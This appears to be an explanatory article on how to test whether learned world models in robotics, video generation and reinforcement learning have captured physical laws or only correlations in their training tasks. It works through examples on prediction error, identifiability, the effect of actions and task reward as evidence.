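# Testing whether a learned world model has captured physics or only correlations in its training tasks

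## What is a world model, and what counts as learning physics?

A world model is a learned system that predicts how an environment will change, often in response to actions. Robots use world models to compare ways of pushing a block before they move, game-playing agents use them to practise without playing the real game, and interactive video systems use them to generate scenes that people can explore. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds. Much of the current work descends from a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who showed that neural networks could learn a compressed model of an environment and that an agent could train inside that model.

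Researchers in robotics, video generation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, guided by a score) now use the term "world model" for quite different systems, and the Shanghai team reports no consensus on what a world model should predict or how to build one. Any of these systems might predict correctly because it has learned something about how objects move, or because it relies on a pattern that happens to hold in its training examples. Correct predictions on more examples of the same kind can't show which explanation is right.

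### One prediction step and one rollout

Most world models have an *encoder*, which turns observations such as camera frames into a *latent state*, the model's internal summary of what it has observed so far. A *dynamics model* takes the latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Some systems add a *decoder*, which turns a latent state back into an observation. With o for an observation, a for an action, z for a latent state and a hat for anything predicted:

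- encoder: zₜ = enc(oₜ)
- dynamics model: ẑₜ₊₁ = dyn(zₜ, aₜ)
- decoder: ôₜ₊₁ = dec(ẑₜ₊₁)

The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats the decoder as optional. The decoder supplies a training signal and lets people look at the predictions, but several strong systems don't use one. The latent state is usually far smaller than the observation. For example, Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder reduced each frame of 64 by 64 pixels to 32 numbers.

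Suppose a 2 kg puck at rest on an air table, where friction is negligible, gets a steady push of 2 newtons (N), and the model works in steps of a tenth of a second. From recent frames, which include an earlier push, the encoder produces a latent state that stands for position 0, speed 0 and mass 2 kg. (Real latent states are lists of unlabelled numbers, and researchers have to find out whether any of them track speed or mass.) The dynamics model combines this state with the push to produce the next state, in which the puck has moved half a centimetre and has a speed of 0.1 m/s. The decoder, if there is one, draws the puck there. During training, the model is then adjusted based on the gap between its prediction and the outcome in the next real frame.

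In a *rollout*, the dynamics model receives no further frames. It takes its own predicted state and the next action as input, predicts the following state, and repeats. After ten steps, a correct model predicts that the puck is 0.5 m away and moving at 1 m/s. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) presents this loop as an algorithm and stresses that it does not depend on a particular goal, so one dynamics model can in principle serve many tasks. However, every error in one step becomes part of the input to the next.

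The earlier push in the example matters because a still picture shows neither speed nor mass, so many models keep a memory of past frames and actions alongside the current frame. Two frames are enough to reveal speed. Mass is a *hidden physical parameter*, a property that affects motion but that no single image shows, and revealing it takes something like a push or a collision.

### What the main families learn to predict

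The systems that researchers test most often differ mainly in their training signal.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, an agent whose world model has a decoder. From each latent state, the model is trained to reconstruct the input, predict the reward (the task's score at that moment) and predict whether the episode continues. Another loss term pulls the predicted next latent state towards the one the encoder produces from the real frame, and a term with a tenth of the weight pulls the encoder's states towards the dynamics model's predictions. The agent learns to act inside 16-step rollouts of the model. It handled more than 150 tasks with one configuration and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data.

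*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) argues that predicting raw observations far ahead is hard and does not necessarily lead to good control, so it drops the decoder. Its model predicts the reward, its own next latent state, and the *value*, the total future reward with later rewards counting for less. A single 317-million-parameter agent learned 80 tasks this way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places TD-MPC2 among the strongest agents of its kind for continuous control (tasks with smoothly varying motor commands) and lists transfer between tasks as an open problem.

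*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) also does without the reward. It trains an encoder and a dynamics model only on recorded frames and actions, and its main loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual next latent states. With that loss on its own, the encoder could map every frame to the same point and make every prediction perfect, a failure called *collapse*. A second term prevents this by pushing the latent states to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. To act, the system encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose rollout ends close to that encoding.

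In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to more than a million hours of internet video. Their base model is trained without actions, by predicting the latent representations of patches missing from a clip. They then freeze the encoder and train a second predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video, with the robot's actions as input. They argue that predicting in latent space lets a model follow a moving object and ignore details nobody could predict, such as the exact position of each blade of grass.

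Video generators, by contrast, produce the frames themselves. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay from a company that builds 3D worlds, classes them as renderers, which output pixels for human eyes. Simulators output the physical state, and planners output actions. On this account, renderers optimise for visual plausibility rather than physical accuracy. The distinction is becoming less clear. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive scenes in real time, and they advertise its physics. The system's product page lists among its limitations that visual details and objects drift over time and that continuous interaction lasts at most about a minute.

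None of these training signals refers to mass, force or friction. If a model learns to represent them, it does so because they help with redrawing, scoring or matching latent states, and other features may help just as much.

### The repainted pucks

A *physical regularity* is a relation between physical quantities that holds across objects, scenes and tasks, such as the law that acceleration equals force divided by mass. A *task-specific correlation*, or shortcut, is a pattern that predicts well in the training tasks but fails when conditions change.

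Suppose that in every training scene red pucks weigh 2 kg and blue pucks weigh 0.5 kg. A 2 N push accelerates a red puck at 1 m/s² and a blue one at 4 m/s². A model that uses colour in place of mass predicts both accelerations perfectly, and it would satisfy any of the training signals above. Its redrawn frames, predicted rewards and latent states would all match their targets. If someone then paints a 2 kg puck blue, the model predicts 4 m/s² but the puck accelerates at 1 m/s². For a 0.5 kg puck painted red, it predicts 1 m/s² but the puck accelerates at 4 m/s². Both predictions are wrong by a factor of four, and the training results would not have revealed the error.

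However, "going by colour" can mean more than one thing. The table gives accelerations in m/s² for three models that are indistinguishable on the original 2 N pushes.

| Test | True value | One fixed answer per colour | Colour stands in for mass | Mass inferred from an earlier push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red puck, 2 kg, 2 N | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red puck, 2 kg, 6 N | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 kg puck in blue paint, 2 N | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
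| 0.5 kg puck in red paint, 2 N | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The model that uses colour as a stand-in for mass has still learned that acceleration is proportional to force, and it fails only when colour doesn't correspond to mass. A repainting test alone would not distinguish it from the model that memorised two numbers, but a test with a stronger push would.

The last model in the table, unlike the others, also needs to observe an earlier push. A repainted puck at rest gives no clue to its mass, so without that push even a model that had learned mechanics perfectly could only guess. *Identifiability* is whether the available observations are enough, in principle, to single out one law or parameter value, and a fair test has to supply enough of them. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces TailWorld, a benchmark built around this requirement.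 In its simpler scenes, a disc strikes a movable pillar, and the bounciness and mass ratio vary while appearance stays fixed. The model first receives a video demonstrating the current rule, then half a second of a new motion, before any collision, and must predict the next five seconds. That half second looks the same under every rule, so only the demonstration can show which one applies. The benchmark compares the prediction with two computed futures, one under the demonstrated rule and one under a rule common in training, so it can detect bias towards the familiar rule as well as inaccuracy.

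A failure similar to the repainted puck example has occurred in a working system. *PhyLatent* (2026) describes a task in which LeWorldModel plans for a robot that must move a cube to a goal. Changing only the scene's appearance, with the robot, cube and goal in the same positions, altered which actions the planner preferred, and the attempt failed. Restoring the original appearance for just the first planning call made it succeed. This is a single run, and a paper that proposes a remedy benefits from showing the fault, but the comparison is well controlled. The paper's broader comparisons on the same task also found cases in which the model ranked states or plans in the wrong order.

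*R²* is the share of variation that a prediction explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and a negative value is worse. With equal numbers of red and blue pucks and 2 N pushes, the true accelerations are 1 and 4 m/s², with mean 2.5 and variance 2.25. The colour model's R² on the training pucks is 1. If someone swaps the colours of all the pucks, every prediction misses by 3 m/s², the mean squared error is 9, and R² is 1 − 9/2.25 = −3. If they repaint only one puck in a hundred, R² is still 0.96, which most readers would take as a sign of success.

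Test conditions are *in-distribution* when they fall within the range covered by the training data and *out-of-distribution* when they do not. The repainted pucks are out-of-distribution even though both colours and both masses appear in training, because they never appear in that pairing. In TailWorld, Xiao and colleagues likewise build every test from a rule and a starting state that each appear in training but never together.

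### Three different claims

People who say that a world model "understands physics" may mean that it predicts the data at hand, that it is useful for a task, or that it holds a rule that works elsewhere. The colour model predicts the data at hand without holding such a rule. A model can also be useful without accurate predictions or a general rule, and it can hold a general rule without being useful. Suppose the task is to pick whichever puck will reach the far wall first. A model that predicts 1 m/s² for red and 1.5 for blue picks blue every time and is always right, although its figure for blue is less than half the true one. A model that represents force and mass exactly but not the position of the wall would be no help for stopping the puck just short of it.

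*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* makes a related distinction between two senses of the term. A world model can be a tool for understanding, which compresses observations into the entities and relations needed to interpret a situation, or a tool for prediction, which is judged by the futures it generates. A model of the first kind may represent the right variables but render poor images, while a video generator may produce realistic futures but fail to track hidden state or what an action would change. The Shanghai team thinks understanding should come first for physical world models, a design priority that someone who wants film footage could reasonably reject.

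Each claim needs its own evidence. Prediction error on fresh samples helps test the first, and *task reward*, the score an agent earns on its task, helps test the second. To test the third, researchers need conditions in which the regularity and the shortcut predict different outcomes, because a model can have low error on familiar data without having learned the underlying law. *Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the training itself, since physical systems that differ in mass, friction or stiffness can produce the same observations and then respond differently to a push.

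### Degrees, ranges and simple models

The third claim usually holds only over a range of conditions, and it means little unless that range is stated. Even the best model in the table may succeed only because friction on the air table is negligible. If it has learned that acceleration equals push divided by mass, it will predict 1 m/s² for the 2 kg puck under a 2 N push, even on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.1. Friction there cancels nearly all of the push, and the true acceleration is about 0.02 m/s². Newton's law still applies, but the model leaves out friction because it was absent from its training. One could fairly say that the model has learned the rule for masses from 0.5 to 2 kg, pushes up to 6 N, negligible friction and any colour, provided that somebody has tested those conditions.

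Appearance can also be a good guide within a range. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) reports a small test with familiar tabletop objects whose weight is evident from their appearance. When the heavier object moved into the lighter one, the model predicted that the contact would push the lighter one along. The paper calls the result preliminary and qualitative, and the test used few scenes and did not systematically vary the mass ratio. Still, the result suggests that shortcuts of this kind arise so easily because, outside the laboratory, objects that look heavy usually are heavy.

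How much physics a model needs depends on its use. Thorpe and colleagues argue for the simplest model that preserves the distinctions relevant to the question. A model for grasping may need to represent contact and friction, and one for pouring may need volume and conservation laws. A model for a safety check may need to represent which positions a robot can reach, but not generate realistic images. By that standard, a machine that sorts pucks by weight as they leave the factory can rely on colour, as long as each colour continues to correspond to the same weight.

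## What does a low prediction error show?

All the systems described above learn by reducing the measured error between their predictions and what followed, so a low *prediction error* on recordings not used in training is the easiest evidence for a developer to produce. It is weak evidence that a model has learned physics, for two reasons. First, an average over a whole image may barely reflect errors in the objects whose motion matters, though a better error measure can fix this. Second, two different laws can predict exactly the same observations, in which case even a perfect error measure can't distinguish them without different data.

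### What the average counts

An image of 64 by 64 pixels might show a white ball of 20 pixels on a black background, where black is 0 and white is 1. The usual measure of prediction error, mean squared error, averages the squared difference between predicted and true brightness over all 4,096 pixels.

Suppose one model reproduces the background perfectly but draws the ball in the wrong place, with no overlap with its true position. Forty pixels are wrong, 20 where the ball should be and 20 where the model drew it. Each contributes 1, so the error is 40/4096, or about 0.0098. Another model puts the ball in the right place but makes the background 0.1 too bright. Each of the 4,076 background pixels contributes 0.01, which adds up to 40.76 and gives an error of about 0.0100, so the model with the correct physics scores slightly worse.

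A model that leaves out the ball and predicts a blank frame has an error of 20/4096, or 0.0049, which is lower than the error for either the misplaced ball or the correct ball on a bright background. Converting the errors to R² doesn't change the order. The variance of the true image is also about 0.0049, so the blank frame scores about 0, the misplaced ball −1.01, and the correct ball on a bright background −1.05.

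When the outcome is uncertain, squared error can favour a physically impossible prediction. Suppose the ball is about to hit a peg and will bounce left or right with equal probability. A model that predicts one side has an error of 0 half the time and 0.0098 otherwise, which averages 0.0049. A model that draws two half-bright balls, one on each side, has an error of 10/4096, or 0.0024, whichever way the ball goes. Drawing both balls minimises the expected squared error, even though a real ball would not split in two.

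A similar failure has occurred in a robot model. In *Frozen Flows Forget*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a system that predicts videos of a robot arm moving objects. In 64-step rollouts, the original version never moved the object. The researchers then trained several repaired versions. On the five hardest demonstrations, the type of repair with the lowest pixel error also had the worst motion. It produced roughly half as much movement as the researchers' preferred repair, and between 31% and 45% of that movement happened in three steps, compared with about 10% in the real videos. A developer choosing by pixel error alone would have picked it. Five demonstrations is a small sample, but the explanation doesn't depend on this particular system. As in the ball example, a nearly still average of the possible futures is the safest guess.

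Large pixel errors are also a poor guide to where the important mistakes are. In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) replaced selected transitions predicted by world models of Atari games with the real ones, to see which replacements corrected the predicted *return* (the total reward, with later rewards counting for less). Replacing the few transitions around a reward or the end of an episode removed a median of 70% of the error in the return. Replacing the same number of transitions, chosen for their large squared pixel errors, removed 15%, about as much as replacing random ones. The models drew the frames around rewards and episode ends as accurately as the others. This experiment measured reward rather than physics, but many of the decisive moments in such games are small physical events, like a ball touching a paddle.

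Small objects can disappear even before a model starts predicting. In one example from *IntPhys 2* (2025), a benchmark of intuitive physics, the video model Cosmos only had to reproduce its input, but a ball disappeared from its output after a few frames while still visible in the input. *IntPhys 2* suggests, speculatively, that this happened because the ball was small.

One response is to weight the pixels. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) addresses the same imbalance, between the few degrees of freedom in a physical state and the tens of thousands of pixels in an image, by giving more weight to the pixels that influence a controller's decision. That works when somebody already has a controller and trusts it to respond to the pixels that matter. Another response is to drop the decoder and compare latent states. In small-scale experiments,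 *Contrastive World Models* (2026) found that a model without pixel reconstruction matched Dreamer, the family of agents that includes DreamerV3, on plain scenes and did much better on scenes with distracting objects or video backgrounds. But a latent error measures only what the encoder keeps, and it can also miss errors in the motion. When Chen and colleagues retrained their system with latent errors alone, the object did move, but 68% of its displacement happened in three steps.

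Even measuring exact positions may not reveal whether a model has the physics right. Robots usually run with a feedback controller that pushes an arm back towards its planned path. If a model has the wrong mass for the arm, the controller compensates, so the arm still follows the path and the trajectory error stays small. The mistake shows up in the force the controller had to apply. *FoLaSim* (2026), which describes a simulator for testing whether robot models have learned dynamics, compared one exact predictor with eight deliberately faulty ones. Tests that included unexplained force and power caught every fault, and the exact predictor passed them all.

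### Two laws, one orbit

*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) uses an object circling a fixed centre to show what can go wrong even when prediction error is measured with exact positions and unlimited recordings. Under one candidate law, inverse-square attraction, the object's acceleration towards the centre is 1/r², where r is its distance from the centre. Under the other, a linear restoring force like that of an ideal spring, its inward acceleration is r. The units make both accelerations equal to 1 at radius 1.

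An object moving in a circle of radius r at speed v needs an inward acceleration of v²/r. At radius 1 and speed 1 that is 1, which both laws supply. The object therefore follows the same circle under either law, with the same position at every moment. A model that contains the wrong law has zero error on the recording, and zero error on any number of fresh recordings of the same orbit. If the two laws were equally likely to begin with, they still are after a million orbits. (A transformer that predicted orbits well without having learned Newton's law, discussed in a later section, shows that the worry is not confined to textbook cases.)

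The laws disagree at every other radius. An object released from rest at radius 2 initially accelerates inward at 1/4 under inverse-square attraction and at 2 under the restoring force. At time 0.4, its radius is 2·cos(0.4), or 1.842, under the restoring force and 1.980 under inverse-square attraction, a difference of 0.138.

Real instruments are noisy, so suppose that each reading of the radius has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best procedure averages the readings from n releases and picks the law whose predicted radius is closer. It picks wrongly when noise shifts the average by more than half the gap, or 0.069, in the wrong direction. The average of n readings has a standard deviation of 0.1/√n, so the chance of picking the wrong law is

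Φ(−√n × 0.138 / (2 × 0.1)) = Φ(−0.689√n),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. After one release the chance is about 25%, and after ten it is about 1.5%. Repeating the circular orbit leaves it at 50% however often anyone does so.

The choice of experiment matters as much as the number of repetitions. The table shows how many releases from rest Yuan and Liu need to reduce the chance of error to 1%, with the same noise.

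| Release radius | Time of reading | Gap between the laws | Releases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.035 | 179 |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.138 | 12 |
| 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.304 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.018 | 679 |

Some new experiments cannot distinguish the two laws. For an object released from radius 1.031, both laws give the same radius at time 0.6, although the paths to it differ. Repeating the experiment does not help if that radius is the only measurement.

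When several laws fit equally well, preferring the simplest, as scientists do, can select the wrong one. Here it would favour the restoring force, which has the simpler formula, even if the true force were gravity. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari, 2026) treats the general case by analysing an ideal observer that starts with some probability for each candidate equation. If the candidates agree on every state the system visits, the observer's final probabilities equal the initial ones. The data then don't help it choose between them, though a good prior may already make the right one likely.

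Gallo and colleagues also found the problem in practice. They changed one setting in Lorenz-84, a three-variable model of the atmosphere, to make it stand still, cycle or behave chaotically. They then tested whether two programs that search for equations could recover the true ones from the recorded states. When they prevented one program from using any term in the true equations, it still reached an R² of 1.00 on held-out data in two of five recordings of a small cycle. The held-out data came from later in the same recording, so the system was still visiting the same states.

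More data helped in some cases. When both programs could choose from a mix of correct and wrong terms, they recovered the equations almost perfectly from about 2,100 samples if the system made a large cycle or moved chaotically. If the system stood still, they failed even with 10,000 samples. Success depended on whether the system visited states where the candidate equations disagree, and chaos alone made no consistent difference.

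### The condition for recovering a law

Yuan and Liu turn the orbit example into a general condition. They describe a law as a function that gives the rate of change of the physical state for every state and control input. They count a law as recovered when an estimate of that function is accurate over a range of conditions chosen in advance. Two formulas that give the same values over that range count as the same law. The experimenter may run and repeat only the experiments on a fixed list, each of which has a cost.

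Under their assumptions, the experimenter can make the error as small as desired, for every law in the candidate class, exactly when *every pair of different laws gives different average readings in at least one permitted experiment*. The condition is necessary by the orbit argument. If two laws give the same readings in every permitted experiment, no procedure can tell them apart, and the worst-case squared error cannot fall below a quarter of the squared distance between them. To show that the condition is sufficient, Yuan and Liu construct a procedure. The experimenter chooses a finite set of experiments that separates all laws differing by more than the tolerated error, lists the readings that a finite number of representative laws would produce, repeats the experiments until the noise has averaged out, and selects the law whose readings match best.

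The condition can hold for one class of candidate laws and fail for a larger one. In the release test, an object under inverse-square attraction falls only from radius 2 to 1.98 by time 0.4. A third law that matches inverse-square attraction at radius 1 and between 1.98 and 2, but differs everywhere else, would pass both the orbit test and the release test. Distinguishing it from inverse-square attraction would take a release from a different radius.

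Even when a law can be recovered, recovering it can also take a large budget. Yuan and Liu consider an experimenter who knows only that the law is bounded and doesn't change too abruptly from one state to the next. In the simplest case, with a single state variable and no control input, halving the typical error takes about 32 times the budget if the experimenter reads positions, and about 8 times if they can read rates of change directly.

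The positive half of the result assumes that the true law belongs to the candidate class, that the noise is Gaussian with a known spread, and that someone can run the experiments. Yuan and Liu state that the positive half does not cover passive video or arbitrary latent states. The negative half is harder to avoid, because neither a larger network nor longer training can distinguish laws that produce identical data.

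### Why calibration is a different problem

In the orbit example, the instrument is known but the motion is uninformative. The reverse can happen when a camera films a puck on an air table from an unknown height. Suppose a 2 N push moves the puck 50 pixels in one second. At 100 pixels per metre, the puck has moved 0.5 m, so it accelerated at 1 m/s² and its mass is 2 kg. At 200 pixels per metre, it has moved 0.25 m and its mass is 4 kg. A stronger push doesn't help, because a 6 N push moves the puck 150 pixels in either case. No sequence of pushes can determine the mass without the scale, which a ruler on the table would provide.

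Yuan and Liu work through a case of this kind, in which a system responds to an input with unknown strength g and a sensor multiplies the state by an unknown factor c. They fix the product of c and g at 1, so the readings don't depend on the individual values. Without calibration, the best possible estimate of the law has an average squared error of 0.0076 at any budget. If the experimenter also reads the sensor at a known state, the error falls to 0.0020 after one such reading and to 0.0000025 after 1,024. Predictions of future readings are equally good with or without calibration.

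A new experiment changes which part of the law affects the readings, while calibration ties the readings to physical units. A ruler would not help with the orbit, where the radius is already known exactly. Much video has no explicit reference for scale, although a viewer may be able to work out the scale from an object whose size they know, or from a falling object if they know the strength of gravity. A model trained on uncalibrated video could predict every frame and leave mass and force undetermined. That is fine for some purposes, but its developers would have a law in pixels rather than metres.

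### When does prediction identify the effect of an action?

Many world models take actions as input, and people use them to predict what would happen if a robot acted differently. A low error on recorded actions doesn't guarantee that these predictions are correct. The distribution p(next state | history, action) describes what followed an action in the recordings, and it can differ from p(next state | history, do(action)), which describes what would follow if someone intervened to set the action.

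*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves that the two are equal under standard assumptions. The assumptions most likely to fail are that nothing missing from the recorded history influences both the choice of action and the outcome, and that the recordings include the action of interest in the situation of interest.

Hidden information can break the equality. Suppose that identical-looking pucks weigh either 2 kg or 0.5 kg, and that a human operator who knows the weights always aims for the same acceleration. The operator pushes the heavy pucks with 2 N and the light ones with 0.5 N, so every puck accelerates at 1 m/s². A model trained on these recordings can predict them perfectly while ignoring the size of the push. If a robot then pushes every puck with 2 N, the heavy ones still accelerate at 1 m/s², but the light ones accelerate at 4 m/s². Yang and colleagues point out that hidden properties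 mislead only when they also affect the choice of action. If the operator had chosen each push at random, the recordings would have shown that a 2 N push leads to 1 or 4 m/s² with equal probability, which is the right prediction for a robot that doesn't know the weight.

A model can fit its recordings perfectly and still be wrong about the physics if the recordings lack some actions, even when nothing is hidden from the model. Suppose drag halves a puck's speed v at each step and a push of size a adds a/2, so the next speed is 0.5v + 0.5a. A demonstrator who wants steady motion always chooses a = v, so the speed never changes. A model that has learned "the next speed equals the current speed", ignoring drag and pushes, fits these recordings perfectly. Once the robot stops pushing, the real puck loses half its speed at each step, but the model predicts that it will keep its speed.

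Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, give conditions under which this cannot happen. They study models with the same kind of training objective as LeWorldModel. They prove that if two quantities are positive, every model that reaches the lowest possible error has recovered both the true state and the true effect of actions, up to a rotation of the latent coordinates:

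- The *transition margin* is the variation that remains in the actions once the state is known, measured in whichever direction varies least. It is zero for the demonstrator who always chooses a = v.
- The *representation margin* is λ_min − λ_max². Here λ_min and λ_max are the shares of variation that can be predicted one step ahead for the least and most predictable directions of the true state. A positive value prevents a nonlinear feature, such as the square of a position, from being easier to predict than the position itself. Shares of 0.85 and 0.9 give a margin of 0.04, while shares of 0.5 and 0.9 give −0.31.

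A positive margin may still be too small to be useful. Suppose the demonstrator's pushes vary randomly around v with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model that ignores pushes now has a squared error of (0.5 × 0.1)², or 0.0025, which is easy to mistake for noise. If a planner tries pushes that vary with a standard deviation of 1, the error is 0.25, a hundred times larger. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that when actions deviate from the demonstrator's habit with standard deviation σ, some models have an error on the broader range of actions that is 1/σ² times their error on the recordings. Other models may do better, so the result doesn't predict the error of any particular system. In their simulations, models trained without random variation in the actions predicted the recorded behaviour accurately and failed on other actions. Planning with the models improved as the variation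 increased.

The assumptions are restrictive. The true dynamics must be linear with Gaussian noise, and each observation must reveal the complete state, which excludes hidden physical parameters such as the mass of a puck at rest. The representation margin is a sufficient condition, and in the simulations the errors changed smoothly as it passed through zero. The guarantee about states may also not extend far. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) had already proved that part for models without actions, and showed that, in the class of worlds it considers, the guarantee holds only if the true states have a Gaussian distribution.

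The leftover rotation can also matter. If the true state consists of the positions of a cup and a knife, a rotated latent state might hold their sum in one number and their difference in the other. Its predictions are just as good, but changing one number moves both objects. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) proves that a further training step can separate the variables, mainly on the condition that no two of them affect exactly the same set of observed quantities.

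The recordings used to train robots often come from skilled demonstrators, who tend to do the same thing in the same situation. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) examined models trained on Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. In the recordings, a robot far from the block nearly always moves towards it. The trained model's predictions responded less to the supplied action when the robot was far from the block, and the model did poorly on a task that required the robot to avoid the block, even though that task used only familiar positions and movements. Training on video of people adds a further difficulty because another model has to infer the actions, which nobody recorded (*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, 2026).

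The most direct remedy is to try actions and observe the results. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) constructs a family of two-action environments in which any method that learns only from demonstrations fails, in the worst case, to match the best available action, even with unlimited data. A single well-chosen intervention removes this shortfall.

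### What low error does establish

Low error shows that a model matches the world, to the measured precision, under the conditions the data cover. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) makes this exact for linear systems by showing that all systems consistent with an experiment must behave identically on the part of the state space that the experiment makes visible, and may differ arbitrarily outside it. In the orbit example, a model with zero error has the correct acceleration at radius 1, whichever law it contains, so it can safely be used to predict where the object will be on that orbit.

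The size of the error also matters. Gallo and colleagues consider an almost circular orbit whose radius varies by up to 1%. The forces predicted by the two laws then differ by at most about 3%. An error small enough to exclude a 3% discrepancy therefore rules out the spring law, but a larger error does not. Halving the variation in radius quadruples the amount of data needed to distinguish the laws.

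A low prediction error also needs a baseline for comparison. Chen and colleagues tested their repaired robot model against a simple cross-fade between the true first and last frames of each video. The cross-fade had the lower pixel error, although it shows a ghostly object fading between two places. It used the real last frame, but the model also received that frame as its goal. Comparing a model with a frozen copy of the first frame, and measuring error only on the moving objects, would show whether the model has predicted any motion. These one-step or short-range comparisons don't show how errors build up over many steps.

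A low prediction error is much stronger evidence when the data include conditions under which the candidate models make different predictions. For the three puck models in the previous section, repainted pucks and stronger pushes together provide those conditions.

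## What does a high task reward show?

Developers also cite task reward as evidence. A high score shows that the agent as a whole does its task well. It is weaker evidence about the world model, because the agent also has a planner, fresh observations at every step and often networks that have learned good actions directly. Any of these can make up for a bad prediction.

### How a poor model can earn a good score

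Some rewards depend on very little physics. The model in the first section that predicted less than half the blue puck's true acceleration still picked the winner of every race, because only the order of the two pucks mattered.

Frequent replanning can also hide large errors in the model. Suppose a motorised cart has to reach a mark 1 m away. It moves 0.5 m per unit of command, but the agent's model predicts 1 m. An agent that plans only once sends one unit, and the cart stops half a metre short. If the agent instead replans after each move, it halves the remaining distance each time. After ten moves the cart is about 1 mm from the mark, although the model predicted twice the actual movement every time.

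A good score does rule out some models, such as one that predicts 0.2 m per unit. With that model, the agent sends five units, the cart travels 2.5 m and ends up 1.5 m past the mark, and each further correction leaves it farther away.

Finally, a high reward can be due to networks other than the dynamics model. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead. A value network estimates the reward after that, and a policy network, which proposes actions directly, supplies some of the candidate plans. If those two networks have learned from experience which situations lead to a good score, the dynamics model has to be roughly right for only three steps.

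An agent that scores better after learning to predict may not have improved because of its predictions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tested a training method that rewards agents for correctly predicting the next state. A control condition on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, rewarded agents for matching the wrong observations. Their predictions became less accurate, but the agents kept much of the gain in task performance.

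### Objective mismatch and value equivalence

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) pointed out that developers train a dynamics model to predict the next state and then use it to maximise reward, but accurate prediction does not guarantee high reward. They trained 1,000 models of CartPole, a task in which a cart has to balance a pole. Models that fitted recordings of expert behaviour better tended to earn more reward, but this trend disappeared on data that covered all the possible states.

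They also deliberately altered one model to lower the reward without making its predictions worse. They changed only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters. The fit to held-out data improved slightly, but the reward fell from 176 to 98 because a small error at one critical moment was enough to spoil the plan.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much a model needs to get right for a given use. Let v be a function that assigns a number to each state, such as an estimate of future reward. For a policy π, the *Bellman update* replaces v(s) with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

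T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ],

where γ is the discount factor, a is the action π chooses and s′ is the state that follows. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that uses only those policies and functions loses nothing by planning with the wrong one.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze where the only reward is for reaching the exit. The value of a square is then γ to the power of its distance from the exit, so with γ = 0.9, two squares that are both three steps away have the same value, 0.729. A model that predicts the agent will move to the first square when it actually moves to the second still gets every value right. Adding another goal can expose the error. If the first square is two steps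 from the new goal and the second is five, their values for that goal are 0.81 and 0.59, so the model now gives the wrong value.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as policies and functions are added, and that with enough of them only the true model is left. In a maze with 100 squares and four moves, four sufficiently different policies and 100 independent functions are enough. A single task's reward usually imposes far fewer constraints.

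### Two conditions for a faithful model

To measure the model separately from the score, researchers need a standard that does not mention reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, propose one. They call a latent world model *faithful* if it meets two conditions once the encoder has seen enough frames:

- *Dynamics equivariance*: dyn(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁. Predicting the next latent state gives the same result as letting the real environment move and then encoding what happened.
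- *State sufficiency*: if two latent states are equal, the underlying physical states are equal too. The encoder must not merge situations that differ physically.

Neither condition is enough by itself. A collapsed encoder, which maps every state to the same latent state, meets the first condition perfectly but fails the second. A model with a perfect encoder still fails the first if its predictions don't account for pushes. The second condition is stricter than value equivalence because it requires the model to keep the whole state, including parts the current task never uses.

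Their measure of the first condition is *latent rollout consistency* (LRC). The model encodes the start of a recorded episode and then predicts H steps ahead from the recorded actions alone, which gives ẑ_H. The encoder separately processes the real observations up to step H, which gives z_H. Then

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H),

calculated across episodes for each latent coordinate and averaged, with more weight on coordinates that vary more. If a latent state were a single number with a variance of 4 across episodes, and the predictions had a mean squared error of 1, the consistency would be 75%. For the second condition, they trained small networks to read the physical state from the latent states, a method with its own weaknesses.

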